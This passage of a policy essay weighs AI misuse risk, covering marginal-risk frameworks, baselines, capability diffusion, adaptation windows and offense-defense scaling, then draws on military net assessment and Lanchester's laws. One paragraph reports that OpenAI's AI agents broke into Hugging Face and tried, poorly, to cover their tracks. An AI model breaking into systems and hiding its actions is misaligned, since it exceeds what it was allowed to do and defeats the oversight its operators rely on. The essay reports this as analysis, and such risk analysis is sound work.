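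Two of their other proposals seem weaker. They would accept a proxy task if performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25, which means the proxy has to account for only a quarter of the variation. They would also forecast the uplift of new models from benchmark scores and keep human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This could work for minor updates, but it could fail badly for a model that makes a jump in capability, because near-perfect scores on narrow tasks revealed little about performance on AISI's cyber range.

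### Six steps from a threat to a marginal risk

Uplift experiments leave out the defender. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put the defender into two of the six steps of their framework for assessing marginal risk. They wrote it for models with open weights, and tried it on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
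|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defenses | Layered security, defenders who search first, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images; efforts to restrict the software do little |
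| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Many real cases; users can adapt a model to depict one particular person |
| 5. Ease of new defenses | Models improve defenders' tools, and defenders have better access to the systems | Models run on a phone or laptop, so only action against distribution is feasible |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them | Abusers can move to anonymous or encrypted platforms |

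They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for intimate images. Both kinds of misuse existed long before open models, so the second step alone would not have produced different ratings. They rated the two differently because of the evidence of new harm and what defenders could do about it.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it does not by itself show that open models add risk. The gaps also help explain why researchers disagreed so sharply. A study showing that a model can describe a dangerous pathogen does not contradict one that finds the same description on Wikipedia, because the two studies address different steps.

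Kapoor and colleagues reached their verdict on software flaws almost three years ago. It depended on an assumption in the sixth step, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. AI systems have since learned to take over simulated company networks, so an analyst would have to redo steps four and five. The framework is still the nearest thing in the AI literature to a net assessment, though it gives no method for measuring how strong a defense is. Kapoor and colleagues say it also cannot weigh a model's benefits against its risks and covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

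### Which baseline?

The fourth step requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four that AI developers use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice to two. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available.

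Suppose a country suffers ten serious attacks a year before modern AI arrives. Ten models are then released one after another, and each raises the current number of attacks by 10%. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase over existing models, but the total has risen by 159%, to about 26 attacks a year. With a pre-AI baseline, the tenth developer would be held responsible for all 16 extra attacks, although withdrawing its model would prevent only about two.

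People who favor the pre-AI baseline worry mostly about this accumulation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let risk grow exponentially. It objects most strongly for open-weight models, because a company can shut off access to a closed model but nobody can recall downloaded weights. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compare the danger to the frog that does not notice the water heating up. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also starts from a world without language models, where analysts can use historical records of how often attacks happened. But those records go out of date, and a control group with 2023 tools is getting harder to assemble now that search engines show AI-written answers.

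The case for a post-AI baseline is that it measures what a developer can change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users may later retrain the model to remove its protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives two further reasons. A fixed standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. But the Forum also describes the accumulation problem, which it calls "risk creep", and does not settle which baseline to use. Among its members in mid-2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for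 its initial assessments, while Microsoft compared its models with whatever was available at the time.

A competitor's model is the most contentious baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths. The problem is worse if companies also count the models they expect rivals to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model adds to those an attacker can already use.

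The two baselines answer different questions, and a net assessment needs both. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would add to the models already out. A hospital deciding how much to spend on security faces all of those models at once, so it needs the total. If *R₀* is the risk before modern AI and *Rᵢ* the risk after the *i*-th release, the separate increases add up to the total:

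$$R_n - R_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - R_{i-1})$$

The developers' own reports cannot currently be combined into a running total, because the companies do not share a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that they are also inconsistent about specifying which kind of baseline they used.

### How capabilities spread

A post-AI baseline also shifts on its own as abilities once limited to a few companies become available to everyone. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chip performance per dollar had been doubling about every two years, and better algorithms had been halving the computation needed for this task about every nine months.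 Together, those rates halve the cost about every six and a half months. Over four years, that is a 160-fold reduction, not far from the actual drop of more than 200-fold.

Falling costs have two effects. In what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. In the performance effect, everyone can train a better model for the same money, including the companies that spend most. Those companies therefore tend to reach each dangerous ability first, and others follow. If costs halve every *T* months, a developer with a smaller budget trails the leader by roughly

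$$T \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{leader's budget}}{\text{follower's budget}}\right)$$

At six and a half months per halving, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would trail by almost two years. An attacker may not have to wait that long, because once any developer publishes the weights of a good enough model, everyone else can use it without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues also list industrial espionage among the ways capabilities spread.

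AISI measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks by comparing the release dates of models that performed about equally well. The open-weight GLM-5.2 came out about four months after the closed models it matched on narrow tasks, and almost seven months after the one it matched on a cyber range. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

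This is good evidence that the lag is well under a year, but weaker evidence that it is shrinking, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two open-weight models. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated what the open models could do, which would make the true lag shorter. It also warns that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The result is also not evidence about the lag in biology.

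An attacker who can afford repeated attempts needs only one success, so average performance may be the wrong measure of whether one model has caught up with another. The open-weight Kimi K3 took over AISI's simulated network once, a few months after Mythos Preview first did, though it still trailed Mythos Preview on average.

### The adaptation window

The time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability is the adaptation window, during which defenders can prepare. Suppose a capability becomes widely available after 7 months and the defense against it takes 12 months to deploy. Society is then exposed for 5 months. If the lag falls to 4 months, exposure lasts 8. In general, if *L* is the lag, *D* the time a defense takes to deploy, and *s* the delay before anyone starts work on it, the period of exposure is

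$$E = \max(0,\; s + D - L)$$

A three-month delay in noticing the problem adds as much exposure as a three-month fall in the lag. Together, they raise exposure in the example from 5 months to 11. Defenders can also start early, which makes *s* negative. Tests that detect a milder form of an ability before the dangerous one arrives are useful because they make this early start possible.

The formula treats a defense as absent until the day it is complete, but most defenses arrive gradually. Suppose organizations adopt one at a steady rate over the 12 months. With a lag of 7 months, 42% of them are still unprotected when the capability spreads, and the total exposure equals about one month with everyone unprotected. With a lag of 4 months, 67% are unprotected when it spreads, and the total exposure equals about 2.7 months. Shortening the lag by less than half therefore more than doubles the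 exposure. In reality, the last organizations may take years to adopt the defense, or never adopt it.

The window can also close early if a thief steals the weights or someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards on the day it comes out. The window can be longer than one calculated from release dates if a developer warns defenders about a capability while the model is still internal, which is why Pilz and colleagues want governments to set up information-sharing arrangements with leading developers.

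*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to use the time available to adapt. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. It describes a cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, and then starts again. Each step uses some of the available time. In a twelve-month window, society might spend two months recognizing the threat, three agreeing on a response and seven carrying it out. Faster software installation would shorten only the last step.

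"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides responses into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For ransomware, criminal penalties might deter attacks, network monitoring defends against them, and backups remedy the damage. Remedies have an advantage when there is little time to adapt, because many of them work against threats nobody has identified yet. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup doesn't need to know which model the attackers used.

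### When both sides invest more

Defenders can use new models too, but Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show why the two sides' gains may not cancel out. The offense-defense balance is how easily attackers succeed relative to the effort defenders must make to stop them. Older definitions treated it as a fixed ratio, so if it takes $3 million of attack to beat $1 million of defense, it takes $6 million to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio depend on how much the defender spends. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through unknown software flaws, growing investment by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

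For example, a wall along half a border achieves little, because an army can go around the end of it. Doubling its length closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as effective. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Maginot Line as a real example. France fortified part of its eastern border before the Second World War but did not extend the line along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of that in its successful invasion. Cost seems to have been an important reason for stopping short, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

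For software, a small calculation gives the same pattern. Take a program with ten unknown flaws. The attacker and the defender each have a chance *p* of finding any particular flaw, independently of each other, and the defender fixes whatever it finds at once. The attacker needs one flaw that the defender missed, so its chance of success is

$$1-\bigl(1-p(1-p)\bigr)^{10}$$

Equally good tools for both sides can make attacks much more likely to succeed before making them less likely. If both sides find 1% of the flaws, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time. At 10% the figure is 61%, and at 50% it is 94%. After that it falls because the defender misses fewer flaws, returning to 61% when both sides find 90% of them and to 9% when they find 99%.

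The defender's recovery depends on fixing flaws immediately, on everyone installing the fixes, and on programmers not adding new flaws as fast as they remove old ones. A well-funded browser maker might already be past the worst point, while a small supplier of hospital software could be heading toward it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense is unlikely to meet the conditions for this pattern, though defense against drone swarms may.

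Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to expect defenders to be slower. Exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending comprehensively, which may require many organizations to work together and keep adapting. They also point out that people with little access to AI, or little understanding of it, may be unable to use it for defense. People who cannot use it would not benefit from a long adaptation window.

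### Normal technology and shrinking windows

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who also worked on the marginal-risk framework, are the best-known defenders of a calmer view. They describe AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* as a tool that people can and should keep under control, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its economic effects to come slowly because companies have to build products, reorganize work and deal with regulation. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that advanced AI will not spread slowly once it exists and that AI progress has no strict speed limits.

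The two sides are closer on misuse than their titles suggest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow organizational adoption doesn't delay attackers, and they think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They conclude that governments should prioritize resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, rather than rely on keeping dangerous models out of circulation. Their main precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became mainly a defensive technology. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, as in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

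In the exposure formula, restricting models lengthens *L*, while resilience shortens *D*. A month gained either way is worth the same today, but a faster way of installing fixes will also help against the next capability, whereas a restriction has to work again for each new model. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo a policy based on restriction. But resilience needs many parts of government to act together, which the US government has a poor record of doing. They raise this problem themselves, and it is the weak point in their argument. If *D* stays long for years, lengthening *L* by a few months is worth more than they allow, though they do accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

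Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, written in September 2026 after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. They wrote that AI agents might soon make cyberattacks widespread and that this was enough to justify urgent action. They admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think events support their view that warning signs come before serious harm, because the agents' misbehavior became widely known when the agents were far from causing serious damage and were bad at covering their tracks.

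Early warning helps only if somebody can act on it in time. Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow economic change because of obstacles such as procurement, retraining and regulation. These obstacles also slow a hospital or school district trying to improve its security, but a criminal group with a downloaded model faces hardly any of them. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that organizations adopt AI slowly, *D* will be long in the places they describe as under-defended, and a lag of 4 to 7 months will not give defenders enough time.

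## How military net assessment works

Two armies with much the same equipment can perform very differently. The US Department of Defense developed net assessment partly to study such differences over long periods. Similarly, a hospital's ability to use a few months' warning depends on its staff, budget and procedures as much as on the tools it could buy.

### The Pentagon's office

CNAS, a Washington think tank, traces the Office of Net Assessment to a 1973 agreement between Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger (CNAS, 2025). The office's task was to give the defense secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including where the United States was ahead or behind and where the competition was heading. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, had spent more than two decades at the RAND Corporation, a research organization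 that advised the US military, and then worked briefly for Kissinger. Schutte (2015) argues in *Casting Net Assessment* that Marshall had formed most of his ideas about the method before he entered government. Marshall ran the office until January 2015, when he was 93.

On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment to close. The memo reassigned its staff and canceled related contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The same day, the Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to fit its priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025).

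Hegseth restored the office in October 2025. It is now smaller and no longer reports directly to the defense secretary, according to Schäfer, Verbovszky and Schaal (2026), in *Net Assessment als strategische Analysefähigkeit*, a study for a German defense institute. The Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026) still lists the director's post as disestablished. The two accounts are probably compatible, because the official list covers senior posts and the head of a downgraded office may no longer qualify.

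Britain's defense ministry set up a counterpart in 2021, the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge, which reports directly to the defense secretary. Schäfer and colleagues also describe a small net assessment cell at NATO headquarters and growing use of the method in Australia.

Outsiders know little about how net assessment is done. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, found no textbooks, and many of the original documents remain secret, so people mostly learned the method by working alongside practitioners. Schäfer and colleagues searched a large research database and found 15 relevant publications with a narrow search and 131 with wider ones. They concluded that the field still lacks a consistent theory or method. Any list of steps is therefore a reconstruction. The one below starts from the four parts that Skypek takes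 from Eliot Cohen, a former aide to Marshall: trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios.

### The method, step by step

Cohen defined net assessment as the appraisal of military balances. Stephen Rosen, who also worked for Marshall, defined it as the study of how national security establishments interact in peace and war. Rosen's definition makes it clearer why describing the opponent is not enough. A threat assessment, which people often confuse with a net assessment, describes only the opponent. Most dangerous-capability evaluations are closer to a threat assessment.

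Assessors begin by choosing a competition to study, usually defined by a region or a type of force. During the Cold War, Marshall's office spent much of its effort studying the nuclear balance and the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe. The choice determines which facts matter. In a study of two rival navies, for example, each side's ability to keep its ships at sea is central, while the number of tanks it has is almost irrelevant.

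Assessors then describe both sides in the same terms. Marshall wrote in 1966 that nobody can estimate a country's military power except relative to another country or alliance. He wanted the comparison to cover each side's training, supply, maintenance and weapons purchasing as well as its forces. The comparison also covers doctrine, meaning how a force intends to fight. Assessors have to be as frank about their own side as about the other, which is difficult when the people supplying the information are also responsible for the weaknesses.

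Organizations often don't behave as an outside planner would expect. In the early Cold War, RAND analysts tried to predict where the Soviet Union would base its bombers. They assumed it would choose sites deep in the interior along the Trans-Siberian Railway, which American bombers would have trouble reaching. Instead, the Soviet air force kept using exposed airfields near the border, which it had built before it had longer-range aircraft. The analysts had not allowed for the habits of a large bureaucracy.

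The next step is to look for asymmetries, areas in which one side has a comparative advantage. In Skypek's example of two imaginary countries, Green has the better air force, while Orange is stronger on land and at sea. Even if their overall strength might seem equal when added up, they would prepare for different wars and fear different things about each other.

An asymmetry can also be a habit that costs one side money. The Soviet military kept building anti-aircraft missiles to protect an enormous border from American bombers, although American ballistic missiles could reach the same targets. Analysts concluded that if the United States built better bombers, the Soviet Union would spend heavily on defenses that would do little to protect it in a nuclear war.

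Assessors also trace trends over many years, because small yearly changes add up. Growth of 3% a year raises a defense budget by 81% over two decades. A slow trend can also produce a sudden change in the balance. In Skypek's example, Green spends ten years buying combat aircraft but cannot afford precision weapons for them. When its economy grows, it buys the weapons and can strike targets in Orange that were previously safe, a change that a count of aircraft alone would not show.

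How the opponent measures the balance also matters, since governments act on their own estimates. Soviet analysts assessed the "correlation of forces", which included political and economic strength as well as weapons. An American who compared only missiles and warheads could have misjudged what would deter Soviet leaders. Assuming that an opponent thinks as you do is called mirror-imaging. David Lilienthal, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained that intelligence estimates of the Soviet nuclear program relied mainly on America's own experience of building a bomb. In 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet nuclear test would most likely come in mid-1953, but it took place in August 1949.

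Assessors then test their ideas in scenarios, often set 20 to 25 years ahead. A common form is the wargame, in which a red team plays the opponent, a blue team plays the United States or its allies, and a control team acts as referee. Schäfer and colleagues value these games mainly for exposing mistaken assumptions and possible surprises, and less for predicting how a particular operation would go. This seems right, because the result of a single game depends heavily on who is playing.

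Net assessment produces a diagnosis and leaves the choice of policy to others. Skypek, following Marshall and the political scientist Paul Bracken, considers this one of the features that distinguish it from other defense analysis. An analyst who also has to recommend a new bomber has a reason to exaggerate the problem it would solve. In practice, though, a diagnosis can make the recommendation fairly obvious, as when an analyst reports that new bombers would lead the Soviet Union to waste money. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that Marshall's office was also meant to help leaders find strategies that exploited an opponent's weaknesses.

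### Counts, scores and Lanchester's square law

Marshall's office used numbers constantly, especially long series of data on forces and spending, but was wary of settling a question with them alone. The simplest tool is the static count, which adds up each side's assets without modeling how they would interact. Marshall objected that a count leaves out what one force could do against the other. His example was the fall of France in 1940, when Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that were about as large and as well equipped as its own. The same issue came up in the 1980s dispute over the balance in Europe and in 2022 forecasts of a quick Russian victory in Ukraine.

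Counts are still useful. Skypek points out that states with larger forces have won most of their wars against states with smaller ones. An analyst who knows nothing else about two armies can reasonably expect the larger one to win.

Weighted unit scores are an attempt to improve on the count. The US Army developed a well-known set in the 1970s. If a side has *nᵢ* weapons of type *i*, and each has a weight *wᵢ* for its quality, the side's score is

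$$S = \sum_i w_i \, n_i$$

If a tank is worth 1 and an attack helicopter 2, a side with 100 tanks and 20 helicopters scores 140, as does a side with 60 tanks and 40 helicopters. But if the first side has excellent air defenses, each of the second side's helicopters might be worth only 1, which would lower the second side's score to 100. A weapon's weight depends on the defenses it faces, so no fixed set of weights is right for every opponent. Booz Allen's index, which averages an AI model's scores for finding flaws and for intrusion, has a similar weakness.

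Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, went a step further during the First World War by modeling how two forces wear each other down. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units still fighting on each side. Each unit of *A* destroys units of *B* at a rate *α*, and each unit of *B* destroys units of *A* at a rate *β*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives *αA dA* = *βB dB*. Integrating both sides shows that one quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

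$$\alpha A^2 - \beta B^2 = \text{constant}$$

If the constant is zero, so that *αA²* = *βB²* at the start, the sides are evenly matched and wear each other down together. If it is positive, *A* wins. When *B* has twice as many units, *B²* is four times *A²*, so each of *A*'s units must be four times as effective (*α* = 4*β*) for the sides to be evenly matched. This is because *A* has twice as many targets to destroy and takes twice as much fire while it does so.

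The law also shows how much depends on when and where forces meet. With units of equal quality, 1,000 against 1,000 is an even fight. But if one army fights the other's two halves of 500 separately, it has about 866 units left after destroying the first and about 707 after destroying the second. A static count gives a ratio of one to one in both cases. Similarly, in 1940 the Allies had more troops overall, but the Germans outnumbered them in some sectors, including the one where they broke through.

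Lanchester's equations simplify combat by assuming that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, that effectiveness never changes and that nobody retreats. If the two sides fire into an area without aiming at particular targets, each side's losses also depend on how many of its own units are there to be hit. The sides are then equal when *αA* = *βB*, so a side outnumbered two to one needs to be only twice as effective. The square law fits a few battles well, such as Iwo Jima, and others badly. An analyst can use it to see which assumptions change the result, but would be unwise to treat its output as a forecast.

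### Tanks in the 1973 war

Marshall became director in the autumn of 1973, around the time of a war that became a standard example of how counting weapons can lead analysts to predict the wrong winner. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel that October with roughly twice as many tanks as Israel had. Surprise helped them make gains at first, but within three weeks Israeli forces had crossed the Suez Canal and advanced toward Damascus.

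Part of the explanation is that Israeli crews recovered and repaired many of their damaged tanks and sent them back into battle, while Egyptian and Syrian forces often left theirs where they had stopped. A repaired tank is almost as good as a new one, but a count made before the war includes it only once.

Lanchester's law gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose side *A* is the smaller one and immediately returns a fraction *r* of its disabled tanks to service. Its rate of loss falls from *βB* to (1 − *r*)*βB*, and the sides are equal when

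$$\alpha A^2 = (1-r)\,\beta B^2$$

If both sides' tanks and crews are equally good and *A* is outnumbered two to one, it needs to repair 75% of its disabled tanks to match its opponent. If its crews are twice as effective, 50% is enough. Real repairs take hours or days, so these percentages are too low, but they show how maintenance and training can together make up for a large difference in numbers.

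Israel also won for reasons other than repair. On 14 October, Egypt sent its tanks beyond the cover of its own anti-aircraft missiles and lost more than 200 tanks. The United States also flew in supplies to Israel. It is hard to tell how much each factor contributed, which is a general problem with learning from single wars. But most of these factors concern how forces operated, which a count of tanks leaves out and which an assessor could have studied at least partly in advance.

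### The same steps applied to AI

The table applies the steps to a possible assessment of criminal groups that use AI models to attack regional hospitals for ransom. The right-hand column covers only defensive capacity.

| Step | Attackers and their models | Working defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the competition | Criminal groups seeking ransom over the next two years | Regional hospitals, their software suppliers and the police |
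| Describe forces, doctrine and organization | Models, money and skilled members; how groups pick victims and collect payment | Alerts that staff read, backups they have tested, and who may shut down a system at night |
| Find asymmetries | Can retry cheaply and look for the weakest hospital | Know their own networks and can disconnect them |
| Trace trends | Cost per successful attack; how quickly open-weight models catch up | Time taken to install fixes; number of unfilled security jobs |
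| Study how each side measures the balance | Expected payment, compared with cost and the risk of arrest | Audit results, or hours of patient care lost |
| Test scenarios | A red team with a current model and a realistic budget | Security staff and managers responding live |
| Diagnose | The obstacle that the model removes | The defense that fails first, and the time needed to recover |

Current evaluations mainly provide evidence for the left-hand column, and most of that evidence is about what the model can do. Much of the other evidence needed is ordinary information about organizations, such as how long a hospital takes to install a fix or whether it has ever restored its records from a backup. Collecting this information depends more on hospitals' cooperation than on AI expertise.

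The step about measuring the balance is easy to overlook, but it changes what a defender would want to know. On a cyber range, an attack succeeds when the model takes over the network. A criminal group wants to be paid. Its expected profit from a takeover is roughly

$$\text{profit} = q \times M - c$$

where *q* is the chance that the victim pays, *M* is the payment and *c* is the cost of the attack. Suppose a group demands $100,000 and 40% of victims pay. If better backups reduce that share to 10%, the group's income per takeover falls from $40,000 to $10,000, even though the model is exactly as good at breaking in as before.

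Computing costs barely affect this calculation. Even if the computing for a takeover cost ten times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the group would keep most of the $10,000 before other costs, such as getting into the network and handling the payment. To discourage such groups, a defender would do better to make victims less likely to pay or arrests more likely. Backups don't help against a group that threatens to publish stolen records.

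Wargaming is the other step that current AI testing mostly lacks. In a game like those Marshall's office used, the defenders would make decisions too, including bad ones. A hospital manager might hesitate to disconnect a network because nurses need it for prescriptions, and the delay could matter more than the quality of the monitoring software. A few games could show which decisions take too long, but they would not produce a reliable probability of success.

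### Where the comparison with military rivalry breaks down

Marshall's office could study one main opponent for decades. The Soviet Union had large organizations with lasting habits, and satellites could photograph its bases. Defenders against AI misuse face no comparable opponent. Possible attackers range from lone amateurs to intelligence services, and defenders may not hear of one until it attacks. An analyst would instead have to describe types of attacker and estimate how many of each there are.

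The number of potential attackers can dominate the result. If 1,000 groups each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a particular disaster in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Studying the typical group would be misleading, because it almost certainly fails. The defenders are also many separate organizations, so no commander can order every hospital to install a fix or move security staff from a well-defended company to a badly defended one.

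Researchers have tried before to extend net assessment beyond rivalry between states. Skypek notes that in 2007 Yee-Kuang Heng examined how to modify it for the campaign against terrorism and the insurgency in Iraq. Insurgents resemble criminals using AI more than the Soviet Union did, because they form small groups that can change quickly and publish no budgets. But an army fighting an insurgency can concentrate on one country and learn about the groups active there. A person who downloads an open-weight model may belong to no group and have no history for an analyst to study.

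The method also suits competition among AI developers, which is a more natural extension because the companies are few and identifiable and compete over years. An analyst could study how each company makes decisions, what its teams have an incentive to do and which advantages it thinks it has. This would help explain how fast models improve or why a developer releases one early, but it would not measure the strength of a hospital's defenses.

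Another difference is that attackers and defenders can use the same AI model. Rival armies sometimes buy the same type of tank, but each tank belongs to only one army, whereas any number of people can run a model at once. When both sides have the same model, the asymmetries between them depend on who is allowed to use it without safeguards, who adopts it first, and who can act on what it finds.

In Lanchester's equations, equal improvements on both sides don't change who wins or how many survive. If both sides become ten times as effective, the battle ends ten times faster. But in the example of a program with ten unknown flaws, equally good new tools at first helped the attacker. The results differ because the two sides interact differently. A destroyed tank stops firing, but a blocked cyberattack doesn't reduce the number of copies of a model that the attacker can run. Analysts therefore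 can't apply Lanchester's law to AI, but they still have the same reason to use such models, which is to see how the interaction affects the outcome.

The method's timescale is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Schäfer and colleagues give 10 to 30 years as the usual period for a net assessment. A study of the Soviet navy that took a year to write was probably still accurate when it came out. Open-weight models now catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks within months, so a year-long study of what criminals could do with AI would be out of date by the time it was published. Projecting AI trends 20 years ahead would be little more than guesswork.

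The older method fits the defenders' side better because defenders change more slowly. A hospital's purchasing rules, staffing and habits may last for years, much as the Soviet air force kept its exposed airfields. An analyst could study how the hospital works in depth and revise the assessment of attackers whenever an important model came out.

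## Where military net assessments have gone wrong

Some of the best-known conclusions analysts have drawn from comparing opposing armies turned out to be badly wrong. Most of the cases outsiders can study come from scholars, think tanks and intelligence agencies, because Marshall's office kept nearly all its assessments secret. These cases are therefore evidence about the kind of reasoning net assessment relies on, and only indirectly about the office.

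### The balance in Central Europe

In the early 1980s, many in the West believed that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could defeat NATO quickly in Europe. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in 1982 that it could not. According to Wikipedia's summary of his article, *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*, the Pact probably could not attack by surprise, it would mobilize too slowly, and NATO could halt its advance in built-up areas.

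The article started a dispute that ran for years in the journal *International Security*. Barry Posen and Joshua Epstein also thought NATO had a reasonable chance. In 1988 Eliot Cohen, the former aide to Marshall, argued that the optimists' models left out too much of what would decide a war, such as whether NATO's governments would agree to mobilize in time.

The optimists also disagreed about method, as The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts. Mearsheimer relied on a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Epstein rejected the rule, citing the military historian Trevor Dupuy's research on past battles. Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data, and Dupuy defended it in 1989. The rule's meaning is also unclear. The Dupuy Institute found three versions in circulation, in which an attacker with three-to-one odds loses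 three times as many troops as the defender, the same number, or a third as many.

A small calculation shows how much depends on such assumptions. Suppose the attacker has *r* times the defender's strength overall and needs *k* times its strength to break through. The defender spreads its forces evenly along the front. The attacker matches them one for one in most places and concentrates everything else. If *s* is the share of the front where it reaches the ratio it needs, then *sk* + (1 − *s*) = *r*, which gives

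$$s = \frac{r-1}{k-1}$$

The table starts from an invented case in which the Pact is one and a half times as strong as NATO, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Overall ratio | Ratio needed | Share of the front open to a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.5 | 3 | 25% |
| NATO mobilizes late and has three-quarters of its forces in place | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Better command and supply make NATO's units 25% more effective | 1.2 | 3 | 10% |
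| Rough ground lets NATO hold two-thirds of the front with a third of its troops | 1.5 | 3 | 13%, all on open ground |
| An attacker needs only two to one | 1.5 | 2 | 50% |

The answer ranges from 10% to 50% for the same two armies. An attacker could also raise the starting figure from 25% to 40% by holding the quiet sectors with half the defender's strength, if it was confident that NATO would not counterattack there.

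Posen (1988), in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, concluded that the two sides' ground forces were roughly equal after crediting NATO for its greater efforts in command and logistics and making what he considered reasonable assumptions about mobilization. An analyst who expected NATO's governments to hesitate to mobilize could accept the rest of his argument and still reach the opposite conclusion. This mattered for spending because, as Posen (1984) had argued in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*, NATO needed a careful assessment of the balance to choose sensibly among possible improvements.

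No war tested any of these estimates, so nobody can say which side was wrong. In 1984, the historian Hew Strachan agreed with Mearsheimer that NATO's defenses were not weak enough to invite an attack. A RAND report cited in Military Strategy Magazine was more pessimistic, partly because of doubts about how long NATO could keep fighting. The absence of a Pact attack only weakly supports the optimists, because nuclear weapons gave Soviet leaders another strong reason not to attack.

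### The Gulf War of 1991

The war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait tested forecasts by some of the same scholars. Shortly before it began, Epstein published a forecast of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 American casualties, including 1,000 to 4,000 dead. Mearsheimer predicted in February 1991, before the ground attack, that fewer than 1,000 Americans would die. About 150 Americans died in combat and fewer than 500 were wounded. Even the low end of Epstein's casualty range was about five times too high. Mearsheimer's forecast was right, but it would also have been right with six times as many deaths.

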